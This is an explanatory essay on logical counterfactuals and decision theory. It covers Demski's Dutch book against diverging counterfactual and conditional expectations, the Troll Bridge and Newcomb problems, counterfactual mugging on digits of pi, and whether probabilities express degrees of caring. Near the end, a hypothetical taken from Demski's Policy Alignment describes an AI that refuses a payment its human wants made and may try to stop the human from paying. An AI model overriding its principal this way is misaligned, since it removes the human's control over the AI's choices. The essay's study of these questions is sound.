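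Taylor replied that the usual approach is even stranger. It has the agent suppose that a program which maximises utility takes the worse option, when the obvious explanation for that choice is that the program maximises something else or nothing at all. Demski found Taylor's approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected the problem to arise. The example seems damaging, because a counterfactual about one's own choice should not change unrelated facts such as the reward for going right. Taylor did not present the idea as a finished theory.

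### Rules without a single right answer

Eisenstat saw no need for correct counterfactuals. Demski resisted this view for a long time because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals were, before realising that Eisenstat wasn't claiming there were any. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares the idea to probability. People trying to discover the laws of probability would have made no progress if they had first insisted on knowing the correct probability of every event. It was more productive to treat degrees of belief as subjective and ask which combinations of them are coherent.

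The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a Dutch book for each law of probability. For example, a person who gives both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" a probability of 60% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each. Together the bets cost $1.20 and pay $1 whether or not it rains. The argument rules out holding both probabilities at once but doesn't determine how likely rain is.

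Chris Leong reached a similar view by comparing counterfactuals to a ship whose parts have all been replaced. We can choose whether to call it the same ship, and some definitions will serve our purposes better than others. Leong thinks counterfactuals are also human constructions, so we should ask which definitions are useful. Consistent suppositions are especially natural, but inconsistent ones may be usable too if we treat them as records. We can derive that the mouse is dead from "the mouse is alive, the cat is alive, the cat is dead", because the statements about the cat contradict each other, but a program that just looks up the mouse in this record finds that it is alive.

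Commenting on Leong's post, Demski agreed that we construct counterfactuals and do not discover them, but put the emphasis on the rules that any rational set must obey. The most basic rule is that counterfactuals must be right about the action taken:

$$C(A \mid B) \wedge B \rightarrow A$$

C(A | B) means "if B were the case, A would be the case". Weak centering guarantees that if C(A | B) and B are both true, then A is true. This somewhat limits which counterfactuals an agent can hold, because the agent can test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action, and must give the counterfactual up if the result doesn't match.

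Demski calls a theory "permissive" if it has this rule and little else. A permissive agent takes whichever action has the highest counterfactual value. It doesn't follow the chicken rule or explore at random. It may still take an action that looks slightly worse to learn something valuable, but it never has to press a button that it thinks might destroy the world. It can also cross the troll's bridge, because a proof that crossing implies disaster doesn't constrain its counterfactuals.

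So much freedom has a drawback. An agent convinced that taking the 10 would ruin it can obey the rule forever by always taking the 5, and an agent in Newcomb's problem can consistently take both boxes. The theory counts both agents as rational. Whether such free choices express what an agent values is a separate question. Eisenstat favoured a theory of this kind until Demski found a Dutch book that seemed to call for a stricter one.

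### The Dutch book

Demski's argument applies to any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, whether its counterfactuals are based on physical causes or on logical dependence. Let C(U | *a*) be the agent's counterfactual expectation of utility for action *a*, and E(U | *a*) its conditional expectation. Suppose that E(U | *a*) is higher than C(U | *a*) and that the agent gives *a* some positive probability P(*a*).

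1. Just before the decision, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet that is void unless the agent takes *a*. If it does, the bet pays U − C(U | *a*).
2. The agent is not choosing an action yet, so it values the bet by its ordinary conditional beliefs. The value is P(*a*) × (E(U | *a*) − C(U | *a*)), which is positive. The agent buys the bet for some smaller amount, 2*d*.
3. As the agent makes its decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for *d*. Every action now comes in two versions, one with the sale and one without.
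4. The agent now values its options by its counterfactuals. If it were to take *a*, it would expect a utility of C(U | *a*), so the bet would be worth nothing. If it were to take any other action, the bet would be void. It therefore prefers to sell, whichever action it takes.
5. The agent has paid 2*d* and got back *d*, so it is down by *d* whatever it does.

If the counterfactual expectation is the higher one, the bookmaker reverses the bet.

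In a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller amounts, for example, box A holds $1, and box B holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw "one-boxing" (taking only box B) and nothing if she foresaw "two-boxing" (taking both). Suppose the agent believes in physical causation and is evenly unsure what it will do. Conditional on one-boxing, it expects $10, but its counterfactual value for one-boxing is only ½ × 10 = $5 because it treats the contents as fixed. A bet that pays U − 5 if the agent one-boxes is worth ½ × (10 − 5) = $2.50 to it beforehand. The bookmaker sells the agent this bet for $2 and buys it back for $1.

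The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will do, and uses only numbers the agent also has. The agent learns nothing between the two offers. Even if considering an action counts as "learning" which action it takes, the agent would sell the bet at a loss in every case, so it had no reason to buy it.

### Objections to the bets

In the example, the agent values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6. If it can work out beforehand that it will therefore two-box, the probability of one-boxing is zero, so the bet is worth nothing and the agent doesn't buy it. Demski accepts that the argument doesn't work against an agent that is certain of its action. The most a bookmaker can win is also proportional to P(*a*), so even large disagreements about unlikely actions cost the agent little. Demski replies that realistic agents are rarely certain, and that a decision theory should give good advice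 even to agents that are unsure whether they will follow it. This seems right, but it leaves out the case that originally motivated logical counterfactuals, in which an agent knows its own program well enough to know what it will do.

It also matters why the agent is uncertain. A commenter considered an agent that takes each action with a small probability because it explores. Such an agent intends to two-box and sell the bet. When exploration occasionally makes it one-box, it hasn't chosen to sell, so it may keep the bet and win, which means a loss isn't guaranteed. Demski answered that the theory still *recommends* a losing pair of trades, even if exploration sometimes keeps the agent from making them.

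Another objection is that buying a bet on one's own action might change the action. Demski suggests making the stakes tiny, so that other considerations determine the action, but a commenter pointed out that a small change in stakes can still tip a close decision. Demski conceded that his reply wasn't completely convincing and that different laws of probability might govern things under one's own control. According to a comment by Demski, Garrabrant holds a similar view, that probability is for things separate from the agent and the consequences of the agent's actions need a different concept.

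Against this, Demski considers an imp who sits on the agent's shoulder and bets on what the agent will do. The ordinary laws apply to the imp, which suggests that they should apply to the agent too. The comparison is weak, as Demski admits, because the imp never makes the agent's choice and so never faces the second offer.

Another commenter questioned why an agent should care about being exploitable when its environment contains no such bookmakers. On this view, rules for belief matter only if they help the agent get what it wants. Demski agreed that this was a weakness and said a formal link to more practical standards would be welcome, but pointed out that betting arguments tend to lead to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

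*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives similar results without Demski's construction. It describes two situations in which an agent that follows causal decision theory voluntarily loses money. In the first, a single choice leads to an expected loss. The second extends this to a series of choices with a guaranteed loss. These results are about causal decision theory, whereas Demski's argument also applies to an agent with some other notion of what its choices affect.

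### Agreeing in fact but not under a supposition

The Dutch book suggests that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, at least for actions the agent might take. The simplest way to ensure this is to define counterfactuals as conditional expectations, as evidential decision theory does. But an agent that does so can't cross the troll's bridge. Demski proposes keeping the two separate and having them agree in the actual world, while allowing them to disagree inside a hypothesis.

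Suppose an agent's counterfactual values and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Because the two agree, a bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The argument against crossing begins by supposing that there is a proof that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation of crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual value can stay at 10, so the agent might still cross because crossing looks best. It then no longer follows that anyone who crosses does so for a bad reason, and the argument fails. Since there is in fact no such proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, and the two values would have differed only if a proof had existed.

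The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations disagree. Demski considers this unfair because the troll would punish every agent that departs from evidential decision theory, and agents that follow that theory don't cross anyway.

Demski chose the two sets of values in this example so that they agree. A general theory needs rules that make them agree as the agent learns, but the rules must not be so strong that any proof about an action immediately determines its counterfactual value. A repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows that the minimal rule is too weak to make the values agree.

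### Still expecting 11

Suppose an agent plays the game with boxes of $1 and $10 every day. It uses a logical inductor that also has prices for counterfactual contracts, which pay whatever the agent would receive from an action. Most of the money belongs to traders who believe in physical causation. They value one-boxing at 10*p* and two-boxing at 1 + 10*p*, where *p* is the current probability of one-boxing. Other traders believe that the prediction changes with the choice, so they value one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1.

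When the agent is nearly certain to two-box, both groups expect two-boxing to pay about 1, and nobody learns anything from the day's result. The groups disagree most when the agent's choice is hard to predict. Suppose *p* is one half, and the agent then one-boxes to learn what happens. It gets 10, so the minimal rule requires the price of the one-boxing contract to go to 10. But the believers in physical causation infer from the agent's one-boxing that box B was full all along, and that two-boxing would have paid 11.

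| Contract | Price at *p* = ½ | Price after one-boxing | Price after two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one-boxing would pay | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| What two-boxing would pay | 6 | 11 | 1 |

A trader from the smaller group buys the one-boxing contract at 5 and sells the two-boxing contract at 6. If the agent one-boxes, the trader gains 5 on the first contract and loses 5 on the second, and the gain and loss are reversed if the agent two-boxes. Either way, the trader earns nothing, even if it predicts every action correctly. The agent never observes what two-boxing would have paid on a day when it one-boxed, so the belief that two-boxing would have paid 11 can last forever.

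The result is different if the seller refunds every bet on an action that the agent doesn't take. Whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes, the trader gains 5 on the contract for that action and gets a refund on the other. The believers in physical causation lose 5 every time and eventually run out of money.

Eisenstat at one point defended the agent that keeps believing in 11, on the grounds that it might think the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. No experiment could refute this, because the agent would never be one-boxing for the money during an experiment. Demski agreed that the agent can't learn anything in such a world, but denied that this justifies a rule that also prevents it from learning in an ordinary one.

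Whether the belief survives is uncertain. Demski looked for a way for the other traders to win and didn't find one, but he didn't prove that they can't. A commenter pointed out that if the price of the untaken action stayed the same, those traders would profit from the action taken and lose nothing on the other. Demski replied that the price would move as long as believers in physical causation controlled most of the money, because seeing the agent's action changes what they think the other action would have paid.

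### Contracts that ignore proofs

Refunds bring back the problem at the bridge. A logical inductor builds a conditional contract from ordinary ones, so proofs can change the conditional contract's price. Once there is a proof that crossing implies −10, the contract on "the agent crosses and gets 10" becomes worthless, and the price of getting 10 conditional on crossing falls to zero.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests making the conditional contract a basic, indivisible item. The payouts and refunds would stay the same, but a proof alone would not settle the contract. Traders who relied on the proof to bet on an explosion would lose money if the agent crossed and the bridge held. The agent would still need the chicken rule, because refunded bets give no information about an action that is sure not to happen. But it could now also cross because the contracts favoured crossing,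 so crossing would no longer show that it had acted for a bad reason.

This gives up the definition of conditional probability as P(A and B) / P(B). Many philosophers already reject it as a definition because the ratio is undefined when P(B) is zero, but they accept the formula whenever P(B) is positive. Demski would allow exceptions even when P(B) is positive.

The contracts also can't be bets on a special kind of sentence. Stalnaker once proposed that the probability of "if A, then B" is just the probability of B given A. Write the conditional as A ⇒ B, and suppose the proposal holds whatever else one learns. We can then split the probability by whether B is true:

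$$\begin{aligned} P(B \mid A) &= P(A \Rightarrow B) \\ &= P(A \Rightarrow B \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \Rightarrow B \mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B) \\ &= P(B \mid A \wedge B)\,P(B) + P(B \mid A \wedge \neg B)\,P(\neg B) \\ &= 1 \cdot P(B) + 0 \cdot P(\neg B) = P(B) \end{aligned}$$

A would then never be evidence for or against B, which is absurd. Demski gave this derivation to a reader who asked whether counterfactuals should be sentences or a kind of conditional probability. The original post had treated the two as nearly interchangeable. They differ in the repeated game, where a counterfactual sentence keeps its price after the agent has done something else, while a conditional bet is refunded.

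One commenter tried to rebuild the Troll Bridge problem for an agent with separate counterfactuals. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if X, the system that produces the counterfactuals, is inconsistent. If X reasons much as Peano arithmetic does, the old argument works inside X. Demski replied that X can be extremely weak, since its conclusions needn't obey logic, but took the worry seriously. A system that starts without logic may learn to believe in something like it. With an unlucky initial distribution of money among the traders, the new contracts could fail in the same way. A pessimistic agent might never cross, and the refunds would protect the traders who had misled it. The proposal therefore allows a rational agent to cross but doesn't require it to.

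### What remained unproved in 2021

Demski described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", provided that the mathematics worked out. But Demski had not yet found a set of rules that provably makes counterfactual and conditional expectations agree over time while still letting the agent cross the bridge, or worked out a version of the indivisible contracts for logical inductors.

The most important missing result was a proof that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as it learns. Demski expected them to, because a patient agent whose two expectations kept disagreeing about an action would find it valuable to learn which was right, and so would keep testing that action. A proof would need to assume that the agent gets enough feedback on its utility and isn't afraid that the test will do irreversible harm. For the permissive theory, it would probably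 also have to exclude problems like Newcomb's, where testing can't show which expectation is right.

Demski also wanted to show that an agent with the stricter counterfactuals would not want to change how it makes decisions, whereas a permissive agent that expected to face Newcomb's problem would. Even if all of this had succeeded, none of the agents would have been updateless, so Demski did not expect them to solve problems in which the best policy requires ignoring something the agent has learned.

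Readers later asked about progress, and one offered their own theory, which was said to handle Troll Bridge and cooperate with copies of itself. It could work from models as well as proofs, but it was not yet fully formalised and had no account of learning. Its choice of one box or two in Newcomb's problem also depended on how the problem was written down.

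## How do an agent's values enter its logical counterfactuals?

Decision theory normally keeps an agent's beliefs apart from its values and combines the two only in an expected utility. A counterfactual such as "if I took the 5, I would get 5" seems to belong entirely with the beliefs. There are three reasons to doubt this:

- The agent's action is the output of a program that contains its utility function. To suppose a different action, the agent may have to suppose that it wants something different.
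- An agent with limited computing power has to weigh results in some worlds that are logically impossible, and these weights are hard to tell apart from values.
- If more than one set of counterfactuals is rational, an agent's choice between them may depend partly on what it values.

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen argues at length for the claim about weights and suggests more briefly that counterfactuals may be partly subjective. The claim about the utility function is only an inference from examples that other researchers used to make different points.

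### Supposing an action the agent dislikes

An agent in the five-and-ten problem might run a program that reads the two amounts, applies its utility function to them, and returns the amount with the higher utility. If it had returned 5, at least one of these three steps would have gone differently. It might have misread the 10 as a 1, preferred smaller amounts, or compared the amounts correctly but returned the wrong one.

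Demski's imagined person, who would "have to be blind" to take the 5, changes the first step. This explanation depends on what the person wants. Someone who can see both banknotes and prefers more money will take the 10, so imagining that they take the 5 with the same preference requires imagining that they can't see the notes. If both notes were tens, taking the other one would need no explanation, and the person could imagine doing so without imagining any change in themselves.

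The agent gets 5 dollars however it explains taking them, but the explanation can change other things it cares about. A person who would take the 5 only if they were blind might conclude that taking it means having 5 dollars and being blind. An agent that explains taking the 5 by supposing that it cares less about money might conclude that it would also have turned down a well-paid job yesterday.

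Schwarz raises the same difficulty in a general form in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose the agent's decision function returns B for one problem and B′ for another. If we suppose instead that it returns A for the first problem, can we still assume it returns B′ for the second? If we can't, the agent will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

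A commenter on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by Demski and Garrabrant, thought that an agent that knows its own action should consider someone "almost like you, but just different enough to make a different choice", instead of asking what it would get by acting otherwise. Garrabrant replied, "Sure. How do you do that?" The reply is fair, because many people fit that description. One might have worse eyesight and another different tastes, and they may lead quite different lives.

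We could change only the last step of the computation, so that the agent still prefers the 10 but returns 5. This leaves its values unchanged, which is close to what functional decision theory aims for. It works less well with a predictor who studies what the agent wants instead of simulating its code. She expects the agent to take the 10 because she knows it likes money. If the supposition doesn't change that preference, we need some other reason for her prediction to change along with the output.

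In all these cases, the agent's values matter only as part of its program. An observer who hated money would have to choose between the same explanations when asking what would have happened if this agent had taken the 5. The examples therefore show that a counterfactual about an action can depend on facts about the agent's values, but not that agents with different values could reasonably disagree about the answer. An argument for that stronger claim has to start from the weights.

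### A mugging that depends on a digit of pi

Counterfactual mugging is the standard thought experiment for showing how these weights matter. Omega, a highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on tails.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

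An agent that doesn't know the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can compare two policies.

| Policy | Result if the digit is odd | Result if the digit is even | Value at even odds | Value once the agent knows the digit is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the agent knows the digit, it wants to be an agent that pays. Once it knows the digit is 8, it wants to refuse, because paying only loses $100.

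Omega needs a logical counterfactual too, because when a digit is odd, it has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Nesov gives the example of the 10,001st digit, which is 5. A crafty agent might plan to pay only if the digit is odd. If Omega predicted the agent's behaviour directly, it would predict that the agent pays, since the digit is odd, and the agent would collect the reward without having been willing to pay in the even case.

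Nesov's Omega therefore edits the agent's program. It replaces the part that calculates whether the digit is odd with the answer "no", then runs the edited program. This program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing. The edit introduces no contradiction, because the result is an ordinary program that differs from the original.

One reader asked how Omega would do this if the question were whether 0 is odd, and concluded that there is no objective answer even for the digit of pi. Omega's calculation depends on the details of its own program, and an agent that knew those details could rewrite itself to win the reward. However, the question has a definite answer if Omega asks only what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can then run the agent's unaltered program on that message. In this version we can set Omega's counterfactuals aside and ask what the agent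 should do.

### Writing a program that will know more

The earlier and later preferences conflict even if the agent never makes a promise. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* shows this with a programming task that builds on a problem by Wei Dai. An AI can't calculate the digit itself, but it has to write a program P that will face Omega and have enough computing power to calculate it. The AI gets P's winnings and bears its losses.

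1. The AI has to settle only one thing about P, which is whether it pays when asked.
2. Making P pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
3. An AI that treats an unknown digit like a coin toss accepts this bet, so it writes a program that pays.
4. When P meets Omega, it can prove that the digit is even. To P, the request may look like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

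If P decided the same way as the AI but had more computing power, it would refuse. The AI therefore doesn't want a successor that shares its way of deciding, so it isn't reflectively stable. To be stable, it seems to need a fixed set of what the post calls "logical degrees of caring", which it would have to keep even after calculating the digit. The post describes this conclusion as startling and asks whether an agent should really accept bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

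### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Benson-Tilsen explains the instability as a change in what the agent cares about. The argument begins with a physical coin:

1. An agent has not yet seen how the coin lands. Its later self will see tails, update its beliefs, and refuse to pay.
2. Paying is worth $4,950 to the earlier agent, so it has an incentive to bind its later self or rewrite it.
3. The earlier agent will accept a loss in the tails world for a gain in the heads world. In this sense it cares about the heads world. The later agent no longer thinks that the heads world is real and ignores what happens there.
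4. The two agents therefore trade off the same results differently, as agents with different utility functions do. It isn't surprising that one wants to change the other.
5. The agent can't obviously escape by caring only about the real world and treating everything else as uncertainty. Its observations always fit more than one possible world, so it has to decide how much the results in each of them count. Agents usually give more weight to simpler worlds, but that is partly a free choice.
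6. We can write these weights as probabilities or build them into the utility function. Either way, they change when the agent updates on what it sees.

Benson-Tilsen calls the weights a caring measure. When the coin is physical, the agent can keep the weights fixed by being updateless. Its later self then follows the earlier self's policy and pays, so the earlier self has no reason to interfere.

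The same argument applies when an agent learns the result of a computation instead of making an observation. An agent can't tell which possible world is real because its data are limited, and it can't tell which worlds are possible because its computing power is limited too. Before it calculates the digit of pi, it has to give some weight to a world in which the digit is odd, although no such world is logically possible. When the calculation ends, that weight drops to zero. This changes the caring measure again, so the earlier agent again has a reason to bind the later one.

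There is no established way to keep the weights fixed in the logical case. Benson-Tilsen's open problem is to find a "thin logical prior", a set of beliefs that would stay fixed and still be good enough for choosing policies.

The weights matter for logical counterfactuals because Benson-Tilsen wants the agent to use the same beliefs to predict the consequences of each policy. The agent's answer to "what would I get by being an agent that pays?" is $4,950 with one set of weights and −$100 with another. If the weights express what the agent cares about, its answers partly do too. Benson-Tilsen doesn't state this conclusion, but it follows quite directly from the two claims.

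An ordinary change of values helps explain why the word "caring" can apply to what looks like a change of belief. Suppose a donor cares equally about two towns but knows that she will soon lose interest in the second. Today she would happily sign a contract that costs the first town $100 and brings the second $10,000. Next year she would want to break it, because she would no longer value the second town's gain. The agent that is about to calculate the digit has the same reason to bind its later self.

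### The same choices from different probabilities

The two changes look alike because an agent's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility. Let P(*w*) be the probability of world *w*, and U(π, *w*) the utility of following policy π there. If Q is any other set of probabilities that gives no world zero, then

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(\pi,w) \;=\; \sum_w Q(w)\left[\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}\,U(\pi,w)\right]$$

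An agent with probabilities Q and the utilities in the square brackets ranks every policy exactly as the original agent does.

For example, take probabilities of 0.5 for an odd digit and 0.5 for an even one. We can replace them with 0.9 and 0.1 if we also multiply all utilities in the odd world by 5/9 and all those in the even world by 5. Paying when asked is then worth

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 10{,}000 \;+\; 0.1 \times 5 \times (-100) \;=\; 5{,}000 - 50 \;=\; 4{,}950$$

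as before. One agent thinks the two cases equally likely and values a dollar equally in both. The other thinks the odd case nine times as likely but values a dollar there only a ninth as much. No choice between policies can reveal which agent we are watching, because every policy has the same value for both.

Learning the digit fits this pattern. When the agent becomes certain that the digit is even, its probability for odd falls from 0.5 to 0 and its probability for even rises from 0.5 to 1. We get the same choices if we leave both probabilities at 0.5, multiply the utilities in the odd world by 0 and double those in the even world. The second description is of an agent that is still just as unsure about the digit but no longer cares what happens if it is odd.

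People usually separate an agent's probabilities from its values by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every world. They can then infer its probabilities from the bets it accepts. The assumption is natural for bets on coins and digits, but it concerns the agent's values, and we can't confirm it from the agent's choices.

The same behaviour can come from an agent's counterfactuals or from its values. Schwarz discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a woman and her clone each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both keep silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish woman who follows functional decision theory keeps silent because her clone's choice would change with hers. A woman who follows causal decision theory may also keep silent, if she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone keeps silent,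 the two serve 2 years in total if she does too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve 10 years in total whatever she does.

Schwarz would build successful agents in this second way, by making causal agents care about others. Further choices can show which way an agent was built. Schwarz points out that a causal agent who cares about others still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Probabilities and utilities are harder to separate by looking at choices, because the adjustment between them works for every problem at once.

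### Probabilities as degrees of caring

If behaviour can't separate the two, one might ask what a probability is supposed to be in the first place. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares four answers:

- Only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is.
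- All possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much I care about each one.

Dai's main objection to all four is that the starting weights are arbitrary. They are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but nobody can specify them without adding information. A common proposal is to imagine a computer running a random program and give each world the probability that the computer would produce it. But someone has to choose the computer, and that choice affects the weights. Dai leans towards reading the weights as how much an agent cares about each world, because arbitrary values are less objectionable than arbitrary beliefs. But this reading adds another hard problem to the ones we already have about values.

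Garrabrant has defended this reading on LessWrong. On Garrabrant's view, believing that a coin lands heads 90% of the time means caring nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. Someone who cares this way would rather be paid a dollar on heads than a dollar on tails, which is different from wanting the coin to land heads. Garrabrant also gives simple worlds more weight because they seem more important. Someone with that preference will prepare for simple things to happen, which Garrabrant considers no different from expecting them.

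Readers worried that beliefs would then become a matter of taste. One commenter on Dai's essay asked why anyone should avoid wishful thinking if there is no fact about which world is real. Dai answered that people don't care only about worlds where everything goes their way, and that they wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets if someone convinced them that all possible worlds were real.

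Garrabrant accounts for mistaken beliefs by distinguishing basic beliefs from derived ones. Someone who thinks the biased coin is fair has probably derived this from a more basic belief, such as that coins behave as they have in the past, and can be wrong about the coin because they may have overlooked something. Only the most basic weights, such as how much simplicity counts, are beyond correction.

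This distinction makes the step from coins to digits harder to justify. An agent's probability of one half for a digit of pi doesn't seem basic, because the agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic, and those axioms already determine the digit. Calculating the digit shows the agent what its other beliefs imply, which is more like finding out that a plan won't achieve one's goal than like acquiring a new goal. Garrabrant kept ordinary probabilities for logical uncertainty and used degrees of caring only for the question of which possible world one is in, though he was open to the idea that inconsistent worlds might need the same treatment. Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore goes further than Garrabrant's similar view.

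### Is the agent only ignorant?

One could describe the case without mentioning values. On this account, the agent cares only about the real world. It makes the best choice it can without knowing the digit of pi, and a better one once it learns the digit. Benson-Tilsen replies that, for physical coins, many worlds always remain possible, so the agent can never stop weighing them against each other. This reply is less convincing for a digit of pi, because a finished calculation leaves only one answer.

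A simple bet shows the limits of the account based on ignorance. Suppose a bet pays the agent $100 if the digit is odd and loses it $100 if the digit is even. Accepting without calculating the digit is worth nothing on average, while calculating it and accepting only if it is odd is worth ½ × 100 = $50. The earlier agent wants its later self to calculate the digit and use the result, so the two do not conflict. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* therefore looks for a decision theory that pays Omega but still calculates the digit for a straight bet.

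The weight on the odd world falls to zero in both the bet and the mugging, so a change in weights is not enough to make an agent unstable. In the mugging, what the agent receives in the odd case also depends on what it would do in the even case, because Omega predicts the agent. Without such a connection between worlds, an agent can let its caring measure change and never regret it.

Someone who prefers to speak of ignorance can therefore also explain the mugging. The earlier agent knows that Omega rewards agents who would ignore a certain piece of knowledge, and it wants to be one of them. This explains why it wants to bind its later self, but it gives the later agent no reason to pay, since that agent knows the digit, cares only about the real world, and would lose $100.

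A comment on Nesov's 2009 post does give such a reason. If Omega makes its prediction by altering a copy of the agent's program and running it, the altered copy will also seem to find that the digit is even. So an agent whose calculation gives "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether the agent is itself the altered copy and the digit is odd. It should act as though it didn't know, so it pays. The commenter pointed out that this agent can still believe a logical truth couldn't have been otherwise, since it is only unsure which truth it is dealing with.

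This solution is attractive because the agent never has to care about an impossible world. But it depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega reasons about the agent's code without running a copy that could have the agent's experiences, an agent that has checked the digit carefully has no doubt left to act on.

### Do impossible worlds deserve any weight?

Some people who would pay when Omega tosses a coin refuse when it uses a digit of pi instead. They can say that the coin could have landed heads, and that on some views it did in another part of reality, where someone received $10,000. But the 10,000th digit of pi isn't odd anywhere, so nobody ever receives the money.

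Nesov came to a similar conclusion in a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. An updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. It learns only where it is in that collection from an ordinary observation, but it can learn what the collection contains from a mathematical result. Nesov compares this to an agent learning its own utility function after being unsure of it. Nesov didn't know in general how an agent should balance its earlier and later points of view, but thought the answer in this puzzle seemed to be "don't pay up". In the 2009 discussion, Nesov had leaned towards paying, after changing sides more than once.

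The comparison is a reason not to call the calculation a change of values. Suppose an agent is instructed to "help the person whose name is in this envelope". It divides its efforts between Ann and Bob until it opens the envelope, and after reading Ann's name it helps only her. It has followed the same instruction throughout, so its goal doesn't seem to have changed.

The earlier agent might still want to bind the later one. It would agree to give up $100 of Ann's money if the envelope names Ann, in return for $10,000 for Bob if it names Bob. After reading Ann's name, it would want to cancel the arrangement. So even if we agree that the agent's values are constant, we still have to decide whether the earlier or the later point of view should prevail.

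Coins and digits also differ less than they first appear to. According to LessWrong's page on logical uncertainty, a coin that landed heads had no chance of landing tails, given the air currents and the movement of the hand that threw it. We still say that tails had a probability of one half, and we can easily imagine it. Different mathematics is harder to imagine, but that alone doesn't show that the agent should treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently when it chooses a policy.

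### Two tests of the weights

If the weights are really values, an agent should be content to keep them. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case that challenges this. The agent pays Omega $100 after a coin toss. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same toss. By the agent's original weights, paying again is also worth $4,950. If Omega comes every week, the agent will have paid $5,200 after a year, and it knows that it will never receive anything.

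A parent who sends money every week to a child abroad may also get nothing back, and doesn't feel cheated. Many people would probably feel cheated by Omega well before the year ended. This suggests that they treated the one half as a belief about the coin rather than a measure of how much they cared about the other outcome. Their reaction is only weak evidence, since an agent that did care equally about both worlds would have no reason to feel cheated.

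In another case, from Demski's *Policy Alignment*, an AI has the first million digits of pi in memory from the start, while the human it is meant to help knows at most a hundred. If Omega asks the AI for money because of a digit that only the AI knows, the AI refuses, although the human wants it to pay. If Omega asks the human instead, the AI may try to stop the human from paying.

The AI and the human may agree completely about what money is for and still disagree about whether the AI should pay in the mugging. Usually such a disagreement would disappear if they shared what they knew. If an AI knows tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, its owner should be happy for it to buy the ticket. In the mugging, the human who learns the digit may come to agree with the AI, but before learning it, the same human would have preferred an AI that paid. A difference in what the two knew at the start has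 much the same effect as a difference in goals, which supports Benson-Tilsen's description of the weights as something like values.

Benson-Tilsen was also puzzled by the idea of a changing caring measure, and described in a comment having naively thought of it as fixed. A fixed measure seems impossible for an agent that has to learn logical facts. Benson-Tilsen therefore wondered whether maximising expected utility might be wrong, because an agent with limited computing power would not be maximising an approximation to what it cares about.

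### Choosing between coherent counterfactuals

Values might also affect which set of counterfactuals an agent uses. Under the coherence theory that Demski adopted from Eisenstat, many sets can be rational. Benson-Tilsen suggests that counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as probability and utility are. In that case, what counts as a good thin prior might depend on human judgement and not on mathematics alone.

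However, subjective judgements aren't always value judgements. Two doctors with the same evidence may give a patient different chances of recovery, though both want the patient to recover. Similarly, two agents might want all the same things but disagree about what an untaken action would have led to. To show that values are involved, one would need to explain why an agent's counterfactuals should vary with what it wants.

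Dai's argument about probabilities offers a possible reason. If no fact and no rule of coherence favours one set of counterfactuals, the choice is arbitrary, and arbitrariness is easier to accept in values than in beliefs. Nobody seems to have developed this argument for counterfactuals. An obvious danger is that an agent free to choose its counterfactuals to suit its wants could tell itself that every rejected option would have been a disaster, and so never regret a choice. The minimal rule of coherence wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to the action the agent takes.

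Stricter rules would leave less room for values. If Demski's Dutch book argument is right, an agent's counterfactual expectation for any action it might take must equal its expectation conditional on taking that action. The agent then can't choose the counterfactual expectation separately, so its values could enter only through the weights it started with.

Paul Christiano agreed with Benson-Tilsen that a good prior might depend partly on human judgement, but thought this mattered less if we ask only for a prior that is "not actively bad", rather than the correct one. In that case, he wrote, "it feels like there ought to be a solution."

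The mugging gives some support to this. Let *p* be the weight the agent gives to an odd digit. Paying is the better policy whenever

$$10{,}000\,p > 100\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{101}$$

Two agents with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 will disagree about how much the policy is worth, but both will pay, because any weight above about 1% is enough. The designer of such an agent therefore doesn't have to find a uniquely correct weight. But if an agent updates in the ordinary way, its weight will fall below that threshold as soon as it calculates the digit, whatever the initial weight was.

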